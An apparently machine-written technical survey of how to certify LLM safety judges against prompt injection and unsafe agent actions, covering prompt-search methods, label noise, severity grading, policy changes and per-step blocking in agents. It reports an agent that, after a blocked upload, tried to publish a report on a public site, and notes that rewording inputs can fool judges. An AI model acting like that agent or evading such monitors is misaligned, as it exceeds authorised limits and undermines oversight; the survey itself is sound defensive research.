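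The problem remains even if the rewriter sees only summary results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with random data and labels, which no classifier could predict correctly more than 50% of the time. They used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 attributes. They kept the attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets and built a classifier from 500 of them, which scored over 63% accuracy on the held-out set.

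Dividing δ by the number of prompts tested does not fix this, because that correction is valid only if the operator chose the prompts in advance. Here the held-out attacks influence which prompts get written, so a valid correction has to cover every prompt that the search could have produced.

That is possible if the search uses very little information from the held-out data. Suppose each rewrite depends on the held-out attacks only through yes-or-no answers. After 40 answers there are 2^40, or about a trillion, possible sequences of answers, each leading to one prompt. Dividing a δ of 10% equally among these prompts raises the minimum number of attacks for a 10% limit to about 285. More detailed answers would create more possible sequences and require more attacks.

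The simplest alternative is to use fresh attacks for every prompt. With 41 prompts, each would need at least 58 attacks, or 2,378 in total.

### CRISP: rewriting prompts with limited feedback

Jawad and colleagues' second procedure, CRISP, starts from one simple prompt and runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a language model can write two new prompts. For the first, it revises the certified prompt that passes the most safe training inputs, aiming to pass up to three of the safe training inputs that prompt blocked. For the second, it revises the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks, aiming to catch up to three of the attacks that prompt missed.

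CRISP tests each new prompt with a version of Guess and Check, a procedure that Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*. It has up to three stages:

- **Guess.** Calculate an upper limit on the miss rate from the training attacks. If it is above α, reject the prompt without using the held-out attacks.
- **Check.** Otherwise, calculate the same kind of limit from the held-out attacks. If it is lower than the training limit, report the training limit. The search then learns only that the check succeeded.
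- **Round.** If the check fails, report the held-out miss rate, rounded down to a coarse grid, plus a safety margin that more than covers the rounding. If no grid is coarse enough to be useful and still valid, stop the search.

Suppose the first prompt tested on BIPIA misses 30 of the 301 training attacks, and α is 20%. Its training limit is 13.6%. If it misses 95 of the 903 held-out attacks, the held-out limit is 12.5%, so the check succeeds and CRISP reports 13.6%. If it misses 120, the held-out limit is 15.5% and the check fails. At these sample sizes no valid grid exists, so the search would stop. (The miss counts are invented.)

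The proof uses the fact that one could run the search for every possible sequence of check results before looking at the held-out attacks. This would give a tree of prompts that is fixed given the training data and the rewriter's random choices. The held-out attacks determine only which branch the real search follows. CRISP assigns the points in the tree shares of δ that add up to at most δ, so the chance that it certifies any prompt with an error rate above α is at most δ.

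The shares are unequal. After i checks with no failures, the next check gets

δ × (6/π²)² / (i + 1)².

With δ at 10%, the first check gets 3.7 percentage points, and the fortieth gets 0.0023 if none has failed. Failed checks reveal more about the held-out attacks, so each one reduces later shares further. An unbroken run of successes therefore requires fewer held-out attacks. The fortieth check in such a run needs at least 102 to support a 10% limit, compared with about 285 when every yes-or-no history gets an equal share.

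CRISP doesn't use the safe certification inputs until the end, when it chooses the certified prompt that passes the most of them.

### Results on prompt injection

Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on two data sets of prompt injections, which are instructions written to hijack an AI system. In BIPIA, they are hidden in documents, while in Deepset they appear directly in user messages. The judges were gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, and δ was 10%. The table gives results on separate test data, with a dash where CPS certified no prompt.

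| Judge and data set | Limit (α) | CPS: miss rate | CPS: safe inputs passed | CRISP: miss rate | CRISP: safe inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| | 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| | 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | 10% | – | – | 2% | 83% |
| | 20% | 5% | 97% | 13% | 95% |
| | 30% | 16% | 96% | 11% | 96% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | 10% | – | – | 1% | 78% |
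| | 20% | – | – | 14% | 85% |
| | 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | 10% | – | – | 4% | 94% |
| | 20% | 9% | 99% | 5% | 99% |
| | 30% | 15% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve settings, but CPS certified none in four of them. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data.

Relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% raised the share of safe BIPIA inputs that CRISP passed with gpt-4o-mini from 58% to 86%. Relaxing it to 30% brought no further gain. CPS passed 84% in the same setting at the 10% limit.

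CRISP's guess stage is a likely reason. BIPIA has only 301 training attacks, and a prompt must meet the limit on those before CRISP checks it on the held-out ones. At a 10% limit, the prompt can miss about 20 of the 301 (6.6%) at the first check and about 10 (3.3%) at the fortieth, even if no check has failed. CPS accepts up to 67 misses among its 903 held-out attacks, or 7.4%. Deepset has only 58 training attacks, so after four checks at a 10% limit, even a prompt that misses none of them fails at the guess stage.

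Jawad and colleagues also ran three optimisers that maximise average accuracy with no limit on misses. The prompts these optimisers produced missed 15–40% of attacks on BIPIA and 7–29% on Deepset. With gpt-5.4-mini on BIPIA, GEPA's prompt passed 95% of safe inputs but missed 40% of attacks.

CPS builds its list with GEPA, which isn't given the limit, while CRISP gives its rewriter both the limit and the current miss rate. CRISP's higher success rate may come more from its rewriting instructions than from feedback from the held-out attacks, since a successful check reveals almost nothing about them. An operator could run similar rewriting on training data alone, fix the resulting list and certify it with CPS. On BIPIA, with 41 prompts and a 10% limit, CPS would still allow about 65 misses among the 903 held-out attacks. Jawad and colleagues did not test this combination.

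They also didn't compare prompt search with an ordinary threshold, although they probably could have for one of their judges. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes losing access to token probabilities after moving from gpt-4o-mini to gpt-5-mini.

To test the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues re-split the BIPIA data 50 times and ran CRISP on each split with gpt-4o-mini. At a 20% limit, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits, with an average test miss rate of 9%. At a 30% limit, it certified one in all 50, with an average test miss rate of 15%. No certified prompt exceeded its limit on the test data, although δ allowed about five failures at each limit.

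In a longer run with gpt-5.4-mini at a 20% limit, the starting prompt failed certification, but the first rewrite passed. The judge approved 50% of safe test inputs after one round and 83% after ten. Another 30 rounds didn't change the selected prompt.

### Results on model outputs

The other two data sets contain a chatbot's replies. In one, the judge looks for replies that reveal a confidential system prompt, and in the other, for replies that disclose private information. Jawad and colleagues report these results for gpt-5.4-mini with a 30% limit.

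| Method | Prompt leaks: miss rate | Prompt leaks: safe replies passed | Private data: miss rate | Private data: safe replies passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 17% | 38% | 52% | 100% |
| ProTeGi (no limit) | 15% | 78% | 13% | 93% |
| GEPA (no limit) | 17% | 58% | 12% | 95% |
| MIPROv2 (no limit) | 6% | 65% | 13% | 97% |
| CPS | 21% | 78% | 15% | 97% |
| CRISP | 8% | 60% | 22% | 96% |

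The certified prompts were no better here than those from ordinary optimisers. On prompt leaks, MIPROv2 missed fewer unsafe replies than CRISP and passed more safe ones. The advantage of CPS and CRISP is the guarantee, but an operator can also certify a prompt from any other source. MIPROv2's prompt missed about 3 of the 52 leaks in the test set. If an operator had chosen that single prompt before seeing those results, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 12.4% with 90% confidence, well below 30%.

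### How useful a limit of 10% to 30% is

With a 10% limit, up to 100 of every 1,000 attacks may get through, and with a 30% limit, up to 300. Either rate is too high if one successful injection could make an AI agent send out private files and nothing else would stop it. Jawad and colleagues recommend certified prompts as one layer of defence among several. If an attack has to get past two judges, the operator can't multiply their limits, because the same attacks may fool both. Without evidence about how the judges' mistakes overlap, the operator can guarantee only the stricter of the two limits.

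The guarantee also covers only one attempt per attack, and misses rose sharply for prompts from ordinary optimisers when attackers could keep trying variations.

Tighter limits are possible with enough data and a good enough judge. For a 5% limit, CPS needs at least 104 attacks, and with BIPIA's 903 attacks it would allow up to 28 misses. CRISP's strictest gpt-5.4-mini prompt missed about 1% of test attacks, so it would probably qualify, but it also blocked 22% of safe inputs. A 1% limit would allow only one miss in 903, which would require a true miss rate well below 1%.

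False blocks are already high at looser limits. At a 20% limit, the certified prompts blocked 14–15% of safe BIPIA inputs, compared with the 0.38% refusal rate that limited the use of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The comparison is rough because BIPIA isn't a sample of ordinary traffic. Still, a judge with these error rates looks better suited to selecting inputs for a stronger judge to examine than to blocking them outright.

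### When no prompt qualifies

An empty result can mean that every prompt on the list misses too many attacks, or that there are too few attack examples to show that a good prompt is good. The upper limits on the prompts' miss rates help distinguish these cases. If a prompt misses 8 of Deepset's 149 certification attacks, its observed miss rate is 5.4% but its upper limit is about 12%, so more attack examples might be enough to certify it at 10%. If the best prompt misses 20%, more examples won't help, and the operator needs a better prompt or a better judge.

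With CPS, the operator can accept a looser limit after seeing the results. The 20 upper limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever α the operator had in mind, so the operator could validly deploy the Deepset prompt with a stated limit of 12%. CRISP's search, however, depends on α, so an operator who might run it at 10%, 20% and 30% on the same held-out attacks should divide δ among the three runs.

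After an empty result, the operator shouldn't write more prompts and test them on the same attacks as if those attacks were new. The operator can instead collect fresh attacks, use a part of δ reserved in advance for a second list, or use a method such as CRISP that accounts for reuse.

Until a prompt qualifies, the operator has no evidence that the judge meets the limit. Deploying the most promising prompt anyway would discard the protection the test was meant to provide. The operator can keep the judge's own misses at zero by sending every input to a person or by blocking everything, but either may make the service not worth running.

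## Wrong labels and grades of severity

The guarantees so far assume that the human labels are correct. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real-world data sets are wrong. A limit on misses is unusually sensitive to such mistakes, because the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring outputs that people labelled unsafe.

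### Safe outputs labelled unsafe

Suppose an operator calibrates on 100 outputs labelled unsafe, but 5 of them are really safe. The judge is good, and its mean scores for safe and unsafe outputs are 4 standard deviations apart, so the 5 safe outputs get the highest scores. With α and δ both at 5%, the umbrella algorithm sets the threshold at the second-highest score, which lets one of the 100 through.

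That score belongs to one of the five safe outputs, and the judge holds back about 69% of safe outputs. If all the labels were correct, the score would belong to an unsafe output and the judge would typically hold back about 3% of safe outputs.

| Safe outputs among the 100 labelled unsafe | Safe outputs typically held back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 69% |

The true miss rate stays far below the limit, so the only harm from the wrong labels is more abstention. A better judge would not help, because the threshold would still fall in the middle of the safe scores. Wrong labels affect measured error rates much less, since 5 wrong labels in 100 can change a rate by at most 5 percentage points.

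A larger calibration set helps only partly. With 1,000 outputs labelled unsafe, 50 of them wrongly, the judge typically holds back 23% of safe outputs, compared with 1% if the labels were correct.

When unsafe outputs are rare, mislabelled safe outputs can also make up much of the "unsafe" calibration set. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, reviewers who mislabel one safe output in 2,000 add about 5 safe outputs to the set. Mislabelling 5% of safe outputs would add 495, and most of the set would then be safe.

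The unsafe set is usually small enough for a second team to recheck completely. The reviewers should not see the judge's scores. If they relabel a truly unsafe output as safe because the judge rated it highly, they remove the kind of example the threshold depends on.

### Unsafe outputs labelled safe

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and label an unsafe output safe. That output never enters the unsafe calibration set, so it has no effect on the threshold. If reviewers miss unsafe outputs at random, the operator only loses some data. But reviewers are more likely to miss subtle cases, which the judge may also misclassify, so the judge may approve more unsafe outputs than the calibration data suggest.

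Let h be the share of unsafe outputs that reviewers overlook, and u the share of those that the judge passes. If the judge's miss rate on the rest is α, then

true miss rate = (1 − h)α + hu.

With α at 5%, h at 10% and u at 60%, the true miss rate is 10.5%, about twice the certified limit. More calibration data from the same reviewers would not reveal the problem, because a test on their labels would count each miss on a mislabeled output as a correct pass.

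An operator who can bound h can allow for the worst case, in which the judge passes every overlooked output. If h is at most 2%, keeping the total share of unsafe outputs that it passes below 5% requires calibrating to a limit of 3.06% on the labelled examples, which raises the minimum number of unsafe examples from 59 to 97. If h could be 5% or more, no positive limit on the labelled examples would keep the total below 5% in the worst case.

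Estimating h is hard because the overlooked outputs are hidden among thousands of safe ones. Checking cases where the judge and the labels disagree finds only the labeling mistakes that the judge caught. To find the ones the judge also missed, the operator needs independent evidence, such as a second expert review of a random sample or reports from users.

### Adjusting the threshold for random label errors

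*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) adapts the umbrella algorithm to handle labelling errors that depend only on whether an output is really safe or unsafe. Under this assumption, a share m₀ of the outputs labelled unsafe are a random sample of really unsafe outputs, and the rest are a random sample of really safe ones. Among outputs labelled safe, a share m₁ are really unsafe. The method requires m₀ to be larger than m₁.

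At any threshold, let A be the share of labelled-unsafe outputs that pass and B the share of labelled-safe outputs that pass. The apparent miss rate is A, and it exceeds the true one by

D = (1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × (B − A).

If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong for the bell curves with means 2 apart, then at a threshold of 1.64 the judge approves 7.9% of the outputs labeled unsafe (A) and 60.9% of those labeled safe (B). The correction subtracts 0.05/0.90 × (60.9 − 7.9), or 2.9 percentage points, from A, which gives the true miss rate of 5%.

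For each candidate threshold, the algorithm calculates an upper confidence limit on the apparent miss rate and subtracts an estimate of D. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the result is at most α. The candidate thresholds and the estimate of D come from separate parts of the data. The correction is zero when there are no label errors, and it can never raise the threshold.

Ignoring random label errors keeps the true miss rate below the target but makes the judge reject more safe outputs. Yao and colleagues use the same two bell curves in an example where 15% of labelled-unsafe outputs are really safe. Bringing the apparent miss rate down to 5% requires a threshold of 2.52. The true miss rate at that threshold is only 0.6%, but the judge rejects 70% of safe outputs, compared with 36% at the correct threshold.

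Operators rarely know m₀ and m₁, so the method uses expert estimates that are meant to understate the label errors. This simulation shows why. It had 2,000 examples with each label, and 5% of the labels in each group were wrong. The miss limit and the accepted chance of exceeding it were both 10%.

| Share of wrong labels the algorithm assumed | Runs that exceeded the miss limit | Average false-block rate |
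|---|---|---|
| 7% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| 5% (correct) | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| 0% (original algorithm) | 0% | 26.8% |

Even with unbiased estimates of the error rates, the rule exceeded its limit in about 20% of runs, because such estimates overstate the label errors about half the time.

The method also worked on real emails and images. On a spam data set, the error to be limited was classifying ordinary email as spam. With random forests, the adjustment cut the share of spam let through from 15.2% to 12.0%, and the rule exceeded its limit in 8.0% of runs, within the accepted 10%. On images from CIFAR-10, where the error to be limited was failing to recognise a vehicle, the rule exceeded its limit in 9.9% of runs. But the researchers created the label errors by flipping labels at random, so their assumption was true by design.

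Zhang and colleagues estimate the error rates along with the classifier, so the rates need not be known in advance. They show that noisy labels alone cannot identify these rates. For instance, if some outputs labelled safe look dangerous, reviewers may have missed unsafe outputs, or some safe outputs may look dangerous. Their method resolves this ambiguity by assuming a particular mathematical relationship between the features of the two classes. It still assumes that, within each class, label errors do not depend on an output's content.

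The assumption that labelling errors don't depend on content is doubtful for safety labels. Reviewers are more likely to mislabel a veiled threat than an open one, or a borderline medical question than a cake recipe. Yao and colleagues leave errors that depend on content to future work. If reviewers mostly overlook subtle unsafe outputs, the true miss rate is higher than the measured one, and an adjustment that can only lower the threshold would raise it further. Careful relabelling is therefore a better first step for a safety gate than a statistical correction.

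### Testing a model with a judge's labels

A judge can itself act as a cheap, error-prone labeller when the question is instead whether a model's overall failure rate is below some limit. The judge labels thousands of outputs, and people label a much smaller set to measure how often the judge is wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the Rogan–Gladen correction, which came up earlier for judges of student feedback. Written for failures, it is

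failure rate = (share flagged − f) / (1 − m − f),

where m is the judge's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. The judge in their simulations misses 30% of wrong answers and flags 10% of correct ones. If it flags 46% of a model's answers, the true failure rate is (46 − 10)/60, or 60%. If it flags 13%, the true rate is only 5%. The raw figure is therefore too low for a bad model and too high for a good one.

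Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same relationship into a test. A model that fails at exactly the limit α would have a share

α′ = f + (1 − m − f)α

of its outputs flagged. The test certifies the model only if the judge flags clearly fewer than that. For 95% confidence, the cutoff is

α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α²m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀],

where n is the number of outputs the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe outputs in the human-labelled set. The last two terms allow for uncertainty about the judge's own error rates.

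Suppose the limit is 5% and people label 310 outputs. The judge misses 1 of the 10 unsafe outputs and flags 3 of the 300 safe ones, so m is 10%, f is 1% and α′ is 5.45%. The judge then labels another 10,000 outputs, for which the cutoff is 4.2%. It flags 380, or 3.8%, so the model passes. The model would not have passed on the human labels alone, because 10 unsafe outputs in 310 give an upper confidence limit of about 5.4%.

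With a weaker judge, the extra labels would be useless. If the judge had flagged 30 of the 300 safe outputs, it would flag about 12.6% of this model's outputs, which is above the resulting cutoff of 11.1%. When failures are rare, such a judge's false alarms on the many safe outputs outnumber its correct flags.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for when using a judge beats using the same human labels in a direct test. If the judge's two error rates are equal and the human-labelled set is large, those rates must be below 14.6% when half of the outputs fail, 4.2% when 5% fail, and about 1% when 1% fail. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, was good enough to beat human labels alone, though the strongest, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

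People can reduce the uncertainty by choosing which answers to label. If the judge in the simulations flags 13% of outputs, Lee and colleagues' approximate rule is to label about four correct answers for every wrong one, because the false-alarm rate matters more.

Prediction-powered inference, an alternative, adds the average gap between human and judge labels to the judge's raw score. Feng and colleagues found that it usually certified good models more often than their own test. However, the gap depends on how common failures are. With the same simulated judge, if half the answers in the test set were correct but only a quarter of those in the human-labelled set were, this method would estimate that 40% of the test answers were correct. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 50% on average, provided the judge's error rates on correct and wrong answers stayed the same.

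The guarantee of Feng and colleagues relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable for counts as small as the one miss and three false alarms in the example. They suggest exact methods such as Clopper–Pearson limits for rare failures. Their test also treats the human labels as correct, and they describe disagreement between people about safety judgments as an open problem.

### Ordered levels of severity

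Some policies grade harm instead of dividing outputs into safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a middle category called "controversial". Under such policies, the dangerous mistake is rating an output as less severe than it is.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data*, limit this error separately at each level. If level 1 is the most severe, the requirement is

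P(rated less severe than level i | truly level i) ≤ αᵢ,

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δᵢ for each level. An operator could, for example, allow 1% of severe outputs to be under-rated but 10% of minor breaches. Subject to these limits, the method tries to minimise the other errors, which consist of rating outputs as too severe.

With three levels, the classifier first rates an output as severe if its estimated probability of being severe is above a threshold. For the remaining outputs, it compares the probability of a minor breach with that of a harmless output and uses a second threshold to choose between them.

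The first threshold comes from severe calibration examples and the umbrella rule. The second comes from examples of minor breaches and depends on the first. A minor breach that the classifier has rated severe cannot be under-rated, so the second threshold can be more lenient than a separate calculation would allow. In a simulation with logistic regression and 5% limits, this adjustment cut the share of harmless cases rated as minor from 8.2% to 4.6%. The share of minor cases that were under-rated rose from 0.6% to 2.0%, still well within the limit.

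Each severity level with an error limit needs its own examples, at least as many as the umbrella algorithm requires. Wang and colleagues found that results changed little once they had about twice that minimum.

Limiting under-rating can increase over-rating. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give an example using *HNPclassifier*, an R package that also accepts scores from an outside model. With 500 simulated test cases at each of three severity levels and 10% limits on under-rating, the hierarchical classifier under-rated 5.0% of the most severe cases and 8.6% of the middle ones, but it rated 60% of the least severe cases as most severe. In another example, where the classes were easier to separate, an ordinary classifier exceeded the 10% limit for the most severe class in 99.6% of 500 runs, compared with 8.4% for the hierarchical one. The hierarchical classifier's overall error was only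 slightly higher, at 22.9% instead of 22.3%.

An operator should check that the error the method limits matches what the system does with each rating. Suppose the system blocks severe outputs and sends minor ones to a reviewer. A severe output rated as minor still reaches a reviewer, but the method counts that error as just as serious as rating the output harmless and releasing it.

### When the policy changes

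Labels can also become wrong because the operator changes the definition of unsafe. Judges often go on applying something close to the old standard even after the new definition is in their prompt, so updating the prompt and keeping the old threshold is often not enough.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 judges, including general models and dedicated safety classifiers, would follow altered safety policies. One altered policy allowed any mention of self-harm but banned all sexual content. Another treated even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On 779 prompts and responses in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new policies required changes to more than 15%. Their accuracy under the original policy was about the same whether or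 not the prompt contained a definition, which suggests that they relied mainly on what they had learned in training.

When the researchers kept the same rules but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2", the judges made more than twice as many of the changes that the altered policies called for, so they had not simply misunderstood the instructions. Most judges could also apply an absurd policy that banned only ball sports. But Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya misjudged 15–45% of cases in which the material was harmful by ordinary standards but did not break the sports rule. The study included models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may follow a changed policy more closely.

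A stricter policy can therefore push a judge's miss rate over its limit without any visible change in the judge. Suppose a new rule makes one more output count as unsafe for every four that already did. If the judge misses 5% of the original unsafe outputs and two thirds of the newly unsafe ones, its miss rate rises from 5% to about 17%.

Recalibrating on labels that follow the new policy restores the guarantee, but the newly unsafe outputs may have high safety scores. The threshold then has to rise above most of them, and abstention jumps as it did with the five mislabelled outputs. Because the errors are now in the judge's scores rather than the labels, the operator may need to reword the task as neutral categories or retrain the judge before calibrating. The operator can reuse the old outputs but must have people reread them under the new policy, including those previously labelled safe,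 some of which are now unsafe.

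## From one decision to a whole agent task

An AI agent works in steps, such as reading a file, running a command and sending an email, and a judge can check each action before it takes effect. The guarantees so far cover one decision at a time, but even a good judge has many chances to miss something during a long task.

### How misses add up

Suppose a task has H steps, each step is unsafe with probability q, and the judge misses unsafe steps at a rate β. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe action passes is

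1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

With β at 5%, q at 2% and 50 steps, each step has a 0.1% chance of letting an unsafe action through, and the chance that at least one gets through during the whole task is about 5%. If an attacker gets the agent to propose 20 unsafe actions in a row, q is 1 for those steps, and the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

Even if the judge's errors aren't independent, the chance of at least one error in the whole task can't exceed the sum of the chances for its steps. In the 50-step task that sum is 5%, so the first figure barely depends on assuming independence. For the 20 unsafe actions the sum is 100%, and the true figure could be as low as 5% if the judge always misses either all 20 or none. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) prove that a risk score for an agent's whole run similarly lies between the largest step risk and the sum of the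 step risks.

The chance of at least one false block also grows with the number of actions in a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that checks a coding agent's actions. Its false-block rate on 10,000 real tool calls was 0.4%, which would mean an 18% chance of at least one false block in 50 independent calls.

### Dividing the limit between steps

An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of an unsafe action in a 50-step task can divide that 5% equally among the steps, which gives each step a miss limit of 0.1%. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that this keeps the chance for the whole task within 5% on average over calibration draws, even if the judge's mistakes within a task are related.

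The operator then needs at least 999 unsafe calibration examples, or 2,995 for a high-probability guarantee with δ at 5%. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of its agent overstepping what a user had authorised, because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it.

With a limit this strict, even the earlier judge, whose means are 4 standard deviations apart, holds back 18% of safe actions, or about nine in a 50-step task.

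The proof allows for every step to be unsafe, which is usually far too pessimistic. If the operator knows that a task contains at most one unsafe step on average, a 5% miss limit per unsafe step is enough, and the minimum number of examples falls from 999 to 19. But an attacker who triggers 20 unsafe proposals would break that assumption.

### Calibrating on whole tasks

The operator can instead treat each complete run of a task, called an episode, as one calibration example. An episode fails if the judge approves any unsafe step, which happens exactly when it approves the unsafe step with the highest safety score. The operator can therefore record that one score for each episode and use these scores to set the threshold with conformal risk control or the umbrella algorithm.

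This removes the division by 50. A 5% limit needs at least 19 episodes for an average guarantee and at least 59 for a high-probability guarantee with δ at 5%. Steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, because only the episodes need to be exchangeable or independent.

Each label takes much more work, however. A reviewer has to read all 50 steps and find every unsafe one, because missing the one with the highest score would make the threshold too lenient. For 59 episodes, that is 2,950 steps. Dividing the limit would still require far more reading if the unsafe examples had to come from ordinary runs. With 2% of steps unsafe, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 steps to find the 999 needed.

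Existing records may lack safety labels for individual actions. The AgentDojo benchmark, for example, records whether an attack succeeded during an episode, but not which actions were unsafe. *What Can Be Enforced?* reports no step-level accuracy for its AgentDojo runs because copying the episode's label to every action would mislabel harmless ones.

Labelling only the final answer is not enough either. Opoku and Banahene point out that an answer can look fine even when the agent retrieved the wrong document or relied on a faulty tool result. A score based only on the answer cannot control such failures by itself, so their method uses audited labels for the earlier steps too.

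The operator also has to decide which episodes count toward the limit. If all episodes count, the limit applies to the share of all episodes in which something unsafe passes, and a judge that passes everything can meet it when unsafe steps are rare. Calibrating only on episodes with at least one unsafe step avoids this problem.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Both approaches assume that the calibration steps resemble the ones the judge will face. But a blocked agent will try something else, so its later steps differ from those in a run without blocking.

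When Claude Code's judge blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent usually finds one or asks the user. But an obstacle can also lead the agent to propose something worse. In one incident, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the judge blocked the attempt.

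Each unsafe action an agent proposes gives the judge another chance to miss. Claude Code returns control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's first test, the judge missed 17% of the 52 overstepping actions. If an agent kept proposing such actions and the misses were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one passing before the third block.

*What Can Be Enforced?* uses two simple systems to prove that data collected without blocking isn't enough to determine how a system behaves with blocking. Each system has two steps, and the judge gives every action the same score. In both systems, the first action is unsafe 10% of the time, and if the judge allows it, the second action is always safe. (The percentages in this example are invented.) Data collected without blocking therefore looks the same for both systems.

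The systems differ only after a block. System A then proposes a safe action, while system B proposes one that is unsafe half the time. To let nothing unsafe through, the operator must block the first action in both systems and the second action in B. This blocks an average of 0.9 safe actions per task in A and 1.4 in B. The operator can't tell the systems apart from recordings made without blocking, however many there are.

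A judge may also need to account for what it has already blocked. In another two-step example from the same paper, a retry is unsafe 60% of the time after a high-risk proposal and 2% after a low-risk one, but the retry's score is the same in both cases. With a 5% limit on unsafe episodes, the best rule that takes the first score into account when judging the retry blocks an average of 0.55 safe proposals per episode, compared with 1.14 for the best rule with a fixed threshold.

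Recordings made without blocking are sufficient if the first block ends the task, because everything before that block happens as it would have without a judge. The operator can then calibrate on whole episodes, counting only unsafe steps that pass before the first block. However, a single false block also ends the task.

### What happened when the judge could block

*What Can Be Enforced?* also tested blocking directly. An agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model attempted AgentDojo tasks in which the data contained malicious instructions meant to redirect it. The study ran 949 episodes without a judge and another 949 with each of two judges.

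| | No judge | 7-billion-parameter judge | 3-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Task success | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but only by blocking more than three quarters of the agent's calls. The judges used different thresholds, so the table doesn't show that smaller judges are safer. The larger judge's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant across the benchmark's task groups.

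Much of the blocking had no safety benefit. In 560 of the episodes, which involved office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a judge. The smaller judge still blocked 85% of calls in those episodes, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

The study then reran the other 389 episodes and compared each pair of outcomes. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without blocking and 5 succeeded only with it. The study attributes those 5 to blocks that diverted the agent into a different attack. Some of those may instead reflect ordinary variation, because results changed slightly between runs even with randomness turned down. With the larger judge, the counts were 29 and 22, so blocking had little net effect.

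The study also found that changing the text a judge reads, without changing the action itself, can substantially raise its miss rate.

The most direct evidence comes from testing the complete system with blocking turned on. If an operator fixes the judge and threshold in advance and sees 4 successful attacks in 389 independent runs, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the attack success rate is 2.3% with 95% confidence. The AgentDojo episodes reuse tasks and attacks, so they are not fully independent. Each additional threshold needs its own runs and a correction for multiple tests, so this approach requires many runs.

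### Regenerating until an output passes

A chatbot can also get repeated chances at a single answer if the system replaces each blocked output with a new one until one passes. Suppose a request produces unsafe outputs 90% of the time, and the judge misses 5% of unsafe outputs and blocks 10% of safe ones. If the attempts are independent, the results are as follows:

| Maximum attempts | Chance that any output is released | Chance that an unsafe output is released |
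|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 52% | 17% |
| 20 | 95% | 32% |
| No limit | 100% | 33% |

A third of released outputs are unsafe however many attempts the system allows, but with more attempts it releases an output more often. If only 1% of the outputs for a request were unsafe, the same judge would release an unsafe one 0.06% of the time with no limit on attempts. Regeneration is therefore most harmful for requests that already produce the most unsafe outputs.

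*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models repeated attempts against an imperfect checker, using a mix of easy and hard tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts a mathematics problem needs before a solution passes, the more likely that solution is to be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that the success lost to wrong acceptances is at most the number of attempts times the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers. A few attempts with a good checker therefore work almost as well as they would with a perfect one.

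The risk grows if the generator learns from rejections and finds outputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) offers a stopping rule that limits the chance that the first accepted output is wrong. The rule compares each new score with the scores of wrong outputs from the same round of earlier, fully labelled runs, and uses the comparison to calculate an e-value, a measure of evidence. When the new output is wrong, the e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 100 at most 1% of the time.

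The rule divides the error limit across rounds. If a 10% limit is split equally over ten rounds, an output needs an e-value of at least 100 to be accepted on its own. The e-value can't exceed the number of earlier wrong outputs from that round plus one, so the operator needs at least 99 of them. A 1% limit with an average guarantee has the same minimum. Hegazy and colleagues use a second set of labelled runs to make the division less conservative.

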